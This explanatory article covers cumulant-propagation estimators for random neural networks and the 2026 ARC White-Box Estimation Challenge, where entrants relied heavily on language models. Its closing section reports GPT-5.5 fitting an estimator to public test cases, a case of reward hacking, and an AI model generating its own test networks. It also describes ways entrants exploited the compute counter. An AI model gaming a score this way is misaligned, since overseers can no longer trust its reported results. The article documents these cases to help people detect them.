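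A more general correction doesn't depend on anyone noticing the spike. It uses the fourth cumulant of d, which is the average of d⁴ minus three times the square of the variance. This cumulant is 0 for a normal variable and 0.301 for d. To first order, it lowers the estimate by 0.301/(24σ³√(2π)), or 0.020, where σ is the standard deviation of d.

| What the estimate takes into account | Estimate | Error |
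|---|---|---|
| Means and variances only | 0.329 | 0.130 |
| Also the covariance | 0.249 | 0.050 |
| Also the fourth cumulant | 0.229 | 0.030 |
| The covariance and the spike at zero | 0.204 | 0.004 |
| True value | 0.199 | |

### Adding higher cumulants

Means are first-order cumulants, and variances and covariances are second-order. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is the part of the average of XYZ that their means and covariances don't account for, and higher-order cumulants are defined similarly. For a normal distribution, every cumulant above order two is zero, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from normal. Wu and colleagues track all cumulants up to some order K. Their method gives 0.329 in the example when K = 1, and follows the numbered steps above when K = 2.

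Higher cumulants pass through a weight matrix as covariances do, with one multiplication by the weights for each neuron involved. The ReLU is harder to handle. Wu and colleagues write it as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are suited to normally distributed inputs. Each cumulant after the ReLU is then a sum of products of cumulants from before it, and the method drops the terms that are too small to matter in a wide network.

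The successive terms of Wright and colleagues' covariance series contain the correlation between two neurons, its square, its cube and so on. In a network of width n, two different neurons typically have a correlation of around 1/√n, which is 1/16 for width 256. If their means are zero, the second term is then only 2% of the first, so dropping it loses little accuracy. In the two-neuron example, where the correlation is 0.5, the same shortcut would raise the estimate from 0.249 to 0.262.

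This reasoning fails when the same neuron appears twice in a cumulant, as it does in a variance. The correlation of a neuron with itself is always 1, so the later terms don't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate these cases separately, by expanding powers of the ReLU as well as the ReLU itself. For K = 2, this makes the variances exact for normal inputs. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarises the cumulants of order K + 1. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

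Higher orders quickly become expensive. A network of width 256 has about 17 million third-order cumulants per layer, counting every ordering of the neurons, and 4.3 billion of fourth order. But for K = 3 and above, the largest of these arrays has a more compact form, which the method can preserve from layer to layer. Using it reduces the cost by a factor proportional to n without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues call this the factorized version. Their formulas for the number of arithmetic operations give the following costs for width 256 and four hidden layers:

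| Highest order K | Main term of the cost | Operations | Squared error shrinks with width as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4n²L | 1.1 million | 1/n |
| 2 | 7n³L | 480 million | 1/n² |
| 3 (factorized) | 30n³L² | 11 billion | 1/n³ |
| 4 (factorized) | 24n⁴L² | 2.1 trillion | 1/n⁴ |

For comparison, running this network once takes about 0.66 million operations, so the K = 2 estimate costs about as much as 700 samples.

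### Accuracy compared with sampling

Wu and colleagues prove that their method matches sampling in wide networks. To reach a mean squared error (MSE) of about ε², sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². The basic version of their method needs at most a constant multiple of this. When ε² is no larger than about 1/n², the factorized version needs time proportional to only n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

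The proof fixes the number of layers and lets the width grow, so it doesn't establish how wide a given network has to be for the method to work. The error is averaged over random weights, so the method could still do badly on unusual networks. The proof also covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it with more work, but for now the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments.

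They tested networks 4 to 256 neurons wide with 2 to 12 hidden layers, using K from 1 to 4 and five random seeds. The reference values came from sampling each network on 2³⁴ inputs, about 17 billion. At width 256, the factorized versions compared with sampling at equal compute as follows:

| Hidden layers | Error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 1 | None, because the method is exact |
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
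| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger once K reaches 4 |

With four hidden layers, the method beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Spreading the sampled inputs more evenly than chance would improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Results for the GELU and tanh activation functions were similar to those for ReLU.

The method does poorly in narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can even increase the error. This is expected, because the method drops terms on the grounds that they are small in wide networks.

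The gains are also measured in counted operations, not running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method is often slower than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimised the code. The count leaves out some redundant work that the current code does but a better implementation could avoid. For networks with two hidden layers, the method was still faster than sampling in running time.

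Wu and colleagues also tested rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a function that gives 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3. They gave the K = 3 method about as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples takes. Its typical error was below 30% even for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695, for which sampling does worse than guessing zero. Another baseline used sampling to estimate the mean and variance of the input to the last function, then assumed a normal distribution. It did worse than the K = 3 method, mostly because it ignored the third and higher cumulants, so the shape of the distribution matters here as it did in the two-neuron example.

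### Why depth hurts

Sampling passes each input through every layer exactly, so its error doesn't depend on the number of layers. Cumulant propagation makes a small approximation at every layer and uses the result to calculate the next one. If the two-neuron network had more layers, for example, the calculation for those layers would start from 0.249 instead of 0.199.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their experiments roughly agree. Under this formula, doubling the number of layers multiplies the error by 4 for K = 2 and by 16 for K = 4. Doubling the layers also roughly quadruples the computation needed for the factorized K = 4 version, but only doubles the computation needed for each sample. The advantage over sampling would therefore shrink with each doubling by a factor of about 32 at K = 4 and 4 at K = 2. This fits the results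 at width 256, where the advantage was about 1,000 with two hidden layers but had disappeared at K = 4 with eight layers.

Widening the network makes up for this, but only if width grows faster than depth. If both double, L/n stays the same and the formula predicts no improvement. ARC lists matching sampling in this case as an open problem, and wrote in the announcement of its public contest that its methods "break down as the depth grows".

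Henry (2026), a contest entrant, measured the K = 2 method's error on networks of width 256 with 32 layers in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*. The AI model Claude wrote the code for these experiments. Given the true means and covariances going into the last layer, one step of the method had a squared error of about 0.0000012. When the method ran through all 32 layers, its error was 52 times larger. So means and covariances are enough for an accurate step even at this depth, and the larger error comes from inaccuracies that build up over the earlier layers.

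Henry then replaced parts of the summary with their true values after every layer. Correcting only the means removed about 97% of the final error. But correcting only the covariances increased the error from 0.00006 to 0.0001, because the errors in the covariances had been cancelling part of the error in the means. Christiano and colleagues warned about such cancelling effects in 2022. Because of them, someone trying to improve the method can't judge a correction by its effect on a single layer. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* lists the contest's networks as 32 layers deep in the first phase and 16 layers deep, but four times as wide, in the second.

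### Averages of random products

ARC has applied a similar idea to problems of averaging a product of many random factors. In one of them, each factor is 1 if a random linear inequality holds for the input and 0 if it doesn't. The product is 1 only if all the inequalities hold, so its average is the probability that every neuron in a layer is active. The two-neuron example includes a small case of this, where a and b are both positive on a third of inputs, rather than the quarter we would get by assuming independence.

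With many factors, the exact product soon becomes too complicated to write down. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a method that multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step. For the inequalities, the simplified result is a low-degree polynomial. The method keeps the parts of the product that are likely to affect the final average. It can identify these in advance because the distribution of the remaining factors is known. Cumulant propagation also calculates one step and then drops what matters least before calculating the next.

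A variant of this approach counts the solutions of random logical formulas, where each factor is one clause of the formula. ARC's methods still lag behind sampling on the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones. When the entries are +1 and −1 instead, matching sampling is trivial because the terms of the permanent are uncorrelated. In general, the approach has worked where the random factors have a lot of symmetry, which one can't expect of a trained network.

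### What random networks leave out

ARC studies random networks because every network starts with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. The base case is an accurate estimate for the untrained network. The inductive step would be updating the explanation after each training step so that the estimate stays accurate as the weights change. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

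Even the base case is incomplete, because the results above are only for MLPs. The Alignment Research Center expects random recurrent networks to be much more difficult. They apply the same weights repeatedly, which makes complicated structure far more likely to arise by chance.

More importantly, a random network hasn't learned anything, and the method relies on this when it drops high-order cumulants. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large. Suppose a network contains three signals that are each +1 or −1 equally often, and the third is always the product of the other two. Any two of them are independent, so their means and covariances are the same as those of three unrelated coin flips. A K = 2 estimate for the average product of all three would be 0, but the true value is 1. Tracking third-order cumulants would solve this case. But if the last signal were the product of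 ten others, the pattern would only appear at order 11, and a layer of width 256 has about 3 × 10²⁶ cumulants of that order.

Wu and colleagues ran one small test in which the weights did not stay random. They trained a network with four hidden layers of width 8 to imitate a random network with four hidden layers of width 16. Gradient descent minimised the K = 2 estimate of the difference between the two networks, instead of a difference measured on samples. The smaller network learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training that used similar compute per step. One possible reason is that the method is reliable only for random weights. Another is that its errors tend to push the weights in the same direction at every step, while random sampling errors partly average out over many steps.

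For larger trained networks, ARC hopes to use an explanation to choose which few high-order cumulants the estimator should track. In the two-neuron example, knowing about the spike at zero improved the estimate much more than adding the fourth cumulant did, but that network was small enough for a person to find the spike by looking at two ReLUs.

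## Letting language models search for better estimators

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd opened the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants tried to beat ARC's estimates for random networks, and ARC encouraged them to use language models as much as they liked. The contest ran until October and is probably the largest public trial so far of AI-assisted search for such estimators. One entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions from the first prize round alone, according to *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's digest of the public write-ups, compiled with a language model's help.

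### The task and the score

An entry is a program that estimates average activations from a random ReLU network's weights, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, and only the last layer counts towards the score. AIcrowd gets its reference values by running each network on a billion random inputs. The score for each network is

mean squared error × max(0.1, compute used / compute budget)

and lower is better. For example, an entry with an error of 2 × 10⁻⁷ that uses half the budget scores 1 × 10⁻⁷.

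| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width × layers | 256 × 8 | 256 × 32 | 1,024 × 16 |
| Budget per network (operations) | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Prizes | None | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Running a network once takes about 2 × width² × layers operations, so in every round the budget pays for about 65,000 runs.

If a sampler halves its number of runs, its squared error doubles and the second factor in its score halves, so the score stays the same. A sampler can only improve its score by using less compute per run or getting more information from each run. A mechanistic estimator uses a fixed amount of compute and has a fixed error, and every reduction in compute improves its score until it reaches a tenth of the budget.

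Phase 1 offered $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 for the three best scores and $10,000 for the best algorithmic contribution, as listed in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Phase 2 doubled each prize. AIcrowd decides the score prizes by rerunning each team's chosen entry on networks that nobody has seen, not by the public leaderboard.

A participant's post on AIcrowd's forum gives 15 November 2026 as the date for announcing the winners. But as of early December, neither ARC nor AIcrowd seems to have published final results for either phase or an assessment of what the contest achieved. All the scores below therefore come from the public leaderboard or the entrants' own tests.

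### Why ARC encouraged language models

ARC gave two reasons. First, it could now work on some of its core problems by hill-climbing, or making many small changes and keeping the ones that improve a score. Second, language models were quickly getting better at this kind of work, and ARC wanted to be ready to use them. It wasn't sure it would learn anything general from strong entries written mostly by models, but thought the experiment was worthwhile.

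The rules allowed any method, including sampling. ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely, as its own method does in wide networks.

The score measures only accuracy and compute, so ARC offered a separate algorithmic contribution prize for the method that most improved its understanding of the problem (*Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, 2026). ARC was less interested in finely tuned constants, heavy use of sampling, and model-written code that nobody could decipher. It also asked entrants to say where they had used language models and to label any model-written explanation they had not checked.

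### How participants worked

504aldo, a one-person team in Phase 2, reports in *Everything we tried* that Claude wrote every line of the estimator, every test script and the running log of findings. The human chose the directions, ran the experiments, read the results and decided what to submit. The log grew to about 90 entries, and 504aldo used it to publish a list of 25 ideas that failed, with a measurement and a suspected reason for most of them.

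Andrei Bulzan relied on models just as heavily in Phase 1. Bulzan's 82-page report, as quoted in the census, describes using "billions of tokens" across several families of models and never touching a line of code in an editor. It also warns that models left to work in a loop tend to get stuck on small variations of one idea. The report's figures took close supervision too. *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801* recounts how Bulzan threw away GPT-5.6's first attempt at one figure and then built it up in small steps. Bulzan advises describing an idea to a model in your own words, because prompts written by models lead to generic results.

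Another entrant, bgrubbs1984, gave the models more freedom, as described in a reply to the census. The entrant handed Claude a list of 200 ideas to try. After a week with little progress, bgrubbs1984 used a feature of OpenAI's Codex that keeps working towards a stated goal, which moved the entry up 10 to 15 places. The entrant normally had two models check each other's facts, but skipped this step for one table, which then needed corrections. The models also failed to read much of the research they were given. bgrubbs1984 reported feeling "kind of worthless" as a contributor.

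Team Puffi found it hard to keep up with what its models produced. It used AI for coding, research and brainstorming, and several times ended up with more results than it understood, which it called "research debt" (*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*).

The amount of work put into an idea is also a poor guide to its quality. Keenan Pepper, who listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author of *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (2026), designed an estimator around a trained attention component. About ninety experiments went into this component. According to the census, it used 61% of the compute, but removing it changed the predictions only in the fifth significant figure. The entry's score would have been 1.3 times better without it.

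### Phase 1: sampling wins at 32 layers

In the warm-up, with eight layers, the best entries appeared to be variants of third-order cumulant propagation with small trained networks added. AIcrowd reported that the best methods in Phase 1, which used 32 layers, tended to be variations of sampling instead.

Much of the improvement came from choosing inputs more carefully. The contest's networks have no bias terms (constants added at each neuron), so doubling an input doubles every activation. This means that the length of the input can be averaged exactly:

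average output = average input length × average output over all directions

With 256 inputs, the average length is about 15.98. The estimator then only has to run the network on unit-length inputs pointing in different directions.

Several teams used the same fixed set of 66,048 directions instead of choosing directions at random. An entrant named skibidi toilet (2026) describes how to build it. The set combines 129 bases, each made of 256 directions at right angles to each other, with the opposite of every direction, which gives 129 × 256 × 2 = 66,048. The bases are mutually unbiased, so any two directions from different bases are about 86° or 94° apart. In two dimensions, the same construction gives eight evenly spaced directions around a circle. Averaging any polynomial of degree five or less over the 66,048 directions gives exactly the same answer as averaging it over all directions.

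Nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reports a squared error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ with such a set, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling. The census counts four complete builds of the set. Bulzan suspects that entrants converged on similar constructions partly because they were asking the same models, so this agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks.

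Two entrants then proved why the set works so well. According to the census, the entrant ely2sh showed that, for infinitely wide random ReLU networks of any depth, a set of directions made of several bases has the smallest expected squared error exactly when every pair of bases is mutually unbiased. Kellen Heraty compared the set with all other fixed sets of up to 66,048 directions with nonnegative weights. For 32 layers, again in the limit of infinite width, none beats it by more than about 0.023% on a standard measure of expected error. Any large improvement would therefore have to come from negative weights or from directions chosen to suit the particular network.

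These theorems are an advance, but they are about sampling. Although the set contains no randomness, the estimator still runs the network on some inputs and assumes that the rest behave alike, so it isn't mechanistic by Winer's working definition. The directions are also the same for every network.

The best documented entries combined sampling with a mechanistic estimate. Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, reports a public score of 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ for such a hybrid. The census describes how it works:

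1. Run the network on the 66,048 directions.
2. Estimate the averages at layer 9 with a form of cumulant propagation, which is still accurate at that depth.
3. Treat the gap between the two as the sampling error at layer 9, and use a fitted formula to predict how much of it reaches the last layer.
4. Subtract three quarters of the predicted error from the sampled answer.

The correction reduced the final error by 17.6% and helped on 34 of 50 networks. Here cumulant propagation was useful for correcting a sample, even though it was too inaccurate to replace one.

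Team Puffi also submitted an estimator that uses no samples. A fourth-order method is more accurate than a third-order one, but at this size it needs roughly a hundred times the budget. Cipo, in *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, rebuilds an approximation of the fourth cumulants after every layer from at most four 256 × 256 matrices, instead of storing the cumulants themselves.

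The idea comes from cosmology, where a large-scale fluctuation changes the variance that astronomers measure within one patch of sky. If a variable is normal but its variance varies, its fourth cumulant is three times the variance of that variance. For instance, suppose a neuron's value is normal with mean 0, and its variance is 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half. The variance then has a variance of 1, so the fourth cumulant is 3. Cipo's matrices describe how the covariances between neurons could vary in this way. The formula is exact in this simple model but only approximate in a network, where Cipo used coefficients it had fitted beforehand on other random networks.

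On 30 test networks, this reduced the error of third-order propagation by 77.2% (95% confidence interval: 68.9% to 83.2%). It also had 48.2% less error than the full fourth-order method, using a tiny fraction of the compute. But its error was still 2.9 times that of plain sampling and 7.9 times that of the best sampling rule tested.

The table compares some of the documented entries. Henry's entry, described in *Phase 1 write-up*, stabilises cumulant propagation with corrections fitted on other networks. The figures for Pepper and the error for Team Puffi's hybrid come from the census.

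| Entry | Method | Squared error (× 10⁻⁷) | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, full budget | Sampling | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Nygaard | Fixed directions | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Team Puffi | Fixed directions and mechanistic correction | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Cipo | Mechanistic | 26.6 | 16.5 |
| Henry | Mechanistic | 58.9 | 10.0 |
| Pepper | Mechanistic | 150 | 19.5 |

Henry's entry has more than twice the error of Cipo's but a better score, because it uses only 17% of the budget.

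The documented entries may not be typical. Prizes based on scores give entrants a reason to keep their methods secret, and most of the leaders did. After AIcrowd removed two entries with implausibly low scores, the best remaining entry was one whose author had not explained how it worked. Its squared error was 0.36 × 10⁻⁷, about a fifth of that of Team Puffi's hybrid.

### The oracle test

The poor results of mechanistic entries at 32 layers could mean that nobody had found the right improvements, or that the approach had reached its limit. The entrant trim_qewas developed a way to tell these apart, which is to replace one of a working estimator's internal quantities with its true value, obtained from a very large sample, and measure the final error. No estimate of that quantity can be better than its true value, so the result limits how much estimating it better could reduce the error, even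 with methods nobody has thought of yet.

Each test took about 15 minutes on a graphics processor, and trim_qewas used them to rule out 54 families of methods. *The Compendium* (2026) by trim_qewas records what each measurement ruled out. The census gives the main results:

| True values supplied at every layer | Score (× 10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|
| Means and covariances | 5.5 |
| Also each neuron's third and fourth cumulants | 0.8 |

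Even a perfect method for means and covariances would therefore have scored only about 1.7 times better than Team Puffi's hybrid. Pepper ran a similar test and concluded that perfecting this kind of estimator would improve the score by about a factor of two.

trim_qewas concluded that no method based on such summary statistics could reach the top of the leaderboard, where the leader at the time was another five times better than the second row of the table. This conclusion no longer holds. The best score left after AIcrowd removed the two suspicious entries was 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, and an estimator with perfect values for everything in the second row would beat it. Nobody knows how to calculate those values within the budget, though.

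The test can also be misleading. When trim_qewas put the true variances into a tuned estimator and changed nothing else, the error became 8.5 times larger. The rest of the estimator had been tuned to compensate for the wrong variances, much as the errors in Henry's means and covariances partly cancelled. The limit is valid only if you replace all the quantities that depend on each other, or retune the rest of the estimator afterwards.

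### Phase 2: a shape that favours mechanistic methods

For Phase 2, ARC and AIcrowd chose wider, shallower networks to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of layers to width, L/n, fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If the squared error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, as Wu and colleagues conjecture, this should reduce the error of a third-order method by a factor of 8³ = 512. Judging by the figures from Cipo and 504aldo, it actually fell by a factor of very roughly 270.

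This was enough to reverse the result. 504aldo puts the score of pure sampling in Phase 2 at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. ARC's example program, which tracks only means and covariances, was already three times better, and 504aldo's final version was about 200 times better than sampling. It improved as follows:

| Version | Squared error (× 10⁻⁸) | Share of budget | Score (× 10⁻⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's means and covariances | 393 | 2% (counted as 10%) | 393 |
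| Third cumulants added | 4.46 | 50% | 22.2 |
| Fourth cumulants approximated | 2.26 | 49% | 11.1 |
| Older terms compressed | 2.13 | 37% | 7.8 |
| Faster matrix multiplication | 2.13 | 25% | 5.4 |

In its published form, third-order propagation would have used 3.7 times the compute budget. Most of that computation comes from how it stores the third cumulants. Every ReLU layer adds a new contribution to them, which the method has to carry through all the later layers. 504aldo first rearranged the calculation to get the same answer with fewer multiplications. Later versions compressed contributions that had passed through more than four layers, because those contributions vary in fewer directions.

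An oracle test showed how far the compression could go. The ReLU step uses only two parts of the third cumulants, one number for each neuron and one for each ordered pair of neurons. When 504aldo supplied the exact values of both, the estimator gave the exact third-order result. Adding errors to the table of pairs gave an approximate rule:

extra squared error ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ × (relative error of the table)²

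The table therefore has to be accurate to about 2% for the error to stay within 10% of the best. One proposed compression had an error of 39%, so 504aldo could reject it without further work.

By 10 September the entry was tenth out of 139. The leader had a lower squared error, 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, and used less of the budget, 16%. 504aldo didn't know how the leader had done it.

### How much understanding the search produced

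Hill-climbing clearly improved the scores but did less for ARC's understanding of why the estimators work. For example, according to the census, the entrant pscamillo found that at 32 layers, multiplying the result of second-order propagation by 0.992 cuts its squared error by about a factor of three. This matches the accuracy of full third-order propagation with one five-hundredth of the compute. Other teams fitted nearly the same number, but nobody has derived it from the mathematics, and it would probably have to be fitted again for networks of a different shape.

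504aldo's shortcut for the fourth cumulants has a similar gap. It replaces a large table with the covariances multiplied by a single number for each layer. The squared error was 4.20 × 10⁻⁸ with no fourth-order information, 2.04 × 10⁻⁸ with the full table and 2.23 × 10⁻⁸ with the shortcut, so the shortcut keeps about 90% of the benefit. Claude offered an explanation of why this works, but 504aldo labelled it unvalidated. After this step, the score improved by another factor of two, nearly all from arithmetic that took less compute.

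Some people involved also had doubts. In the discussion of Bulzan's report, Cipo wrote that the score might not be helping to solve the underlying problem, and that Phase 1 had discouraged people from trying mechanistic approaches. In the same thread, AIcrowd's Sharada Mohanty noted that language models had done most of the writing in many of the technical reports, and that most reports would have been easier to review if people had spent a few more hours on them.

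On the other side, Heraty's and ely2sh's theorems explain why a method works and how much room for improvement is left, which a leaderboard can't show. Cipo and 504aldo both found, for networks of very different shapes, that much of the useful fourth-order information can be rebuilt from quantities related to the covariances. This finding describes how random networks behave, and it may lead to a better method than tracking ever higher cumulants. In Phase 2, where mechanistic methods could win, the same kind of hill-climbing produced better mechanistic methods. What people learned seems to have depended heavily on which networks ARC chose.

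Publishing the work also let other people correct and improve it. After 504aldo released the code and the log, another entrant tested the fourth-cumulant shortcut and found that it held almost exactly at the first layer but hardly at all by layer 15. The two entrants had measured different parts of the fourth cumulants, but the test also exposed a mistake in the write-up, which mixed up measurements from before and after the ReLU, and 504aldo corrected it. Someone else improved the score by 3.5% by changing one constant in the published code, the minimum block size in the matrix multiplication.

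## Checking an estimator that an AI system wrote

Language models wrote much of the code in the contest, sometimes faster than the entrants could understand it. A good score from such a program may mean that the method is good. It may also mean that the model fitted the program to the test networks, the contest undercounted the program's computation, or someone measured the error wrongly. All of these happened in 2026. The checks below are in the order it makes sense to run them, since studying how an estimator works is of little use if its score is not real.

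### Does it work on fresh networks?

The simplest check is to run the estimator on networks that were not used to develop it. In the warm-up round, an entrant called violeta was using GPT-5.5 in a loop to improve an estimator when the score suddenly got much better. The entrant then asked a different language model to check the work, and it found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the estimator to the public test cases. *A technique census of Phase 1* lists this as a documented case of reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way its designers did not intend.

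violeta then banned fitting to the tests. Later, Anthropic's model Fable started generating test networks of its own. violeta could not tell whether this was a harmless way to get more data or another way to game the score, and banned those networks from evaluation too. The second model was useful because the evidence was there in the code, but it only looked because a person had noticed the jump in the score. Fitting that improved the score gradually would have been easier to miss.

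AIcrowd ran every Phase 1 entry on 50 public networks and 50 private ones, so that a gap between the two would reveal overfitting. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant, marius_binner, pointed out that one entry used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which suggests that it treated the public networks differently. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) confirms that some entries were clearly overfitting to the public networks, and even to their names. AIcrowd allowed this, but warned that it was unlikely to help anyone win a prize.

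Only the private rerun counts for the score prizes, and each team can nominate up to two entries for it. AIcrowd generates the networks from secret random seeds that neither phase has used, and it generates enough of them to separate close results. This protects against tuning entries to the test networks better than the 50 private networks do, because those stay the same for every entry, and a team could submit up to 50 entries a day in Phase 1. Information can also leak from the platform during a contest. In *Three levers that work, a budget argument that was wrong*, amalgonim (2026) disclosed that ordinary participants could read the scores of other people's entries, and that reading them had changed the team's own work.

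Honest tuning can also overfit. Kellen Heraty tried slightly more aggressive settings for skipping neurons that contribute little. According to the census, these settings improved results on the development networks but worsened them on fresh ones, so Heraty kept the old setting.

A gap in error between two sets of networks can arise because one set is easier, without any overfitting. Pepper reports a squared error of 1.50 × 10⁻⁵ on the public networks and 1.70 × 10⁻⁵ on the 40 networks used to choose the final version. On two sets of 100 networks that played no part in the choice, the error was 1.70 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.63 × 10⁻⁵. If the choice had overfitted, the error on the 40 networks should have been clearly lower than on the unused ones, and it wasn't. The public networks are probably easier. According to the census, Pepper drew 20,000 random sets from the larger public dataset, and only 0.19%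 had an average as low as the leaderboard's set.

### Is its cost counted honestly?

The score multiplies the error by the share of the compute budget used, so computation that the counter misses improves the score just as greater accuracy does. If the counter misses half of a sampler's computation, the sampler can draw twice as many samples for the same recorded computation, which halves its error. At the launch, ARC warned that the counter was "definitely hackable" and made entrants responsible for not hacking it, even if a language model had written their code.

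During Phase 1, AIcrowd found two kinds of gap in how it measured compute. First, the counter undercounted some operations and missed others entirely, and many entries exploited this. AIcrowd corrected the counts and regraded the affected entries. Second, entrants could do arithmetic outside the counter, where compute was estimated from running time at a rate meant for one processor core. Programs had access to several cores, so some entrants ran ordinary sampling on all of them while being measured as if they used one. AIcrowd checked a random subset of entries and found that the vast majority had not done this. It then limited each program to one core. A participant who replied to the announcement estimated that this changed the scores at the top of the leaderboard by a factor of about six, but calculated that arithmetic outside the counter still added only about half as much to an entry's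 measured compute as the same arithmetic inside it.

Measuring computation by time also made the scores unreliable. *Recommendation*, a post by another participant, reports that identical code got quite different scores at different times because its speed depended on how busy the grading machines were. It argues that the score should depend on the algorithm, not the hardware, and lists three possible remedies: capping the uncounted time, penalising it more heavily, or forbidding uncounted computation.

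For Phase 2, AIcrowd chose the third option and also kept a cap. AIcrowd explains that the contest measures how accurate a method is for a fixed amount of computation, which is only meaningful if everyone's computation is counted the same way. A program may spend up to 0.4 seconds per network on uncounted bookkeeping, but it may not do real arithmetic in that time. Automated checks run on every entry. AI agents help examine some of the flagged entries, and a person reviews anything still unresolved. Checking can continue after an entry appears on the leaderboard, so a published score may still turn out to be invalid.

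The two leading entries in Phase 1 scored about 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, while the best remaining one scored 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Both disappeared when AIcrowd recomputed the leaderboard in August, and almost every other score stayed the same. There is no public technical explanation (the census calls them "removed, not explained"), so it is not known whether the entrants exploited the counter, matched the test data in some way or did something else. Other entrants had meanwhile put serious work into inferring what kind of mathematics could produce such scores, which shows that an unchecked result can mislead people who had nothing to do with it.

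Audits of the counter can also miss errors. The entrant qi_zhang5 tested the counter's standard operations, found no way to make it undercount computation, and concluded that the leading entries weren't using one. But the census also reports that the entrant mliston found a case in which the counter recorded about half of what it should have for one operation. After using it in an entry that ranked 11th, mliston told AIcrowd and declared the entry invalid.

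Some tricks are hard to classify because they are normal optimisations in one program and a way around the budget in another. AIcrowd said the counter could not distinguish the two uses and left the decision to ARC. ARC checks prize contenders by hand and considers whether a trick mainly serves to draw more samples than the budget should allow.

### Does each part do any work?

An estimator can have a valid score and still contain parts that do nothing. In Pepper's entry, an attention component meant to adjust the estimated covariances between pairs of neurons used 61% of the computation but did nothing. According to *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, which Pepper posted as keenanpepper, this became clear only when parts of the finished estimator were removed one at a time for the write-up.

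There were three pieces of evidence. The numbers that control how much of certain inputs the component receives had shrunk almost to zero during training. Switching off the component's output raised the squared error only from 1.63252 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.63286 × 10⁻⁵. Deleting its code gave exactly the same predictions as switching off its output, which shows that it had no effect by any other route. The deletion reduced the share of the budget used from 13.6% to 5.5%.

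| Part removed | Share of cost | Error compared with the full estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Attention component | 61.2% | 1.00 times |
| Correction to the covariances | 2.3% | 3.53 times |
| Correction to the third cumulants | 1.5% | 1.72 times |
| Both corrections | 3.8% | 2.30 times |

Such tests need care because removing a part measures how much the rest of the estimator has come to depend on it, which can be very different from how much the part added. The table shows that removing both corrections does less harm than removing only the first. Training had adapted the parts to each other, so the second correction increases the error when the first is missing. When Pepper first added the covariance correction to an earlier version, the error fell by 12%, but removing it from the final version more than tripled the error. Pepper recommends reporting both the effect of adding a part and the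 effect of removing it.

It is still unclear why the attention component stopped working. A similar component was very useful in a research version that tracked the third cumulants exactly, but that version exceeded the whole budget. In the submitted version, the component received less accurate inputs and covered only one in eight pairs of neurons at each layer. Either the other corrections had made it redundant, or it could not help under these conditions. Retraining the estimator with the attention component as its only correction would distinguish between these explanations, but Pepper had not done this.

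Useless parts also distort comparisons between methods. Pepper calculates that the submitted estimator's error was 3.9 times what sampling would have had with the same number of operations. After the deletion, that ratio falls to 1.35. It rises to 2.5 if the sampler saves computation by skipping neurons that never fire, which a serious sampler would do.

### Is the measurement right?

All the error figures so far assume that the test is correct, but language models often write the tests too. One common test separates variance from bias in the error of an estimator that uses random numbers. Variance is the scatter between runs with different random numbers. Bias is the error that would remain if you averaged infinitely many runs. More computation reduces the variance but not the bias, so it matters which is causing the error.

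Suppose you run the estimator three times on each network. Averaging the three runs divides the variance by three and leaves the bias unchanged:

average squared error of one run = bias² + variance

squared error of the three-run average = bias² + variance/3

If the first is 3.0 and the second is 1.4, the difference of 1.6 is two thirds of the variance, so the variance is 2.4. The squared bias is then 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6. The averaged figure of 1.4 is too high to use as the squared bias because it still includes a third of the variance, which would make even an unbiased estimator appear biased. If the limit for squared bias were 1.0, this estimator should pass, but it would wrongly fail if 1.4 were used.

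According to the census, three of violeta's test scripts contained this mistake, and it reversed at least one verdict. One method had failed its test because it appeared biased, but its corrected squared bias was about −2 × 10⁻⁸, which is consistent with zero. The corrected value can be slightly negative because it is the difference between two noisy measurements. violeta could correct the verdict because the raw results of each run were still available.

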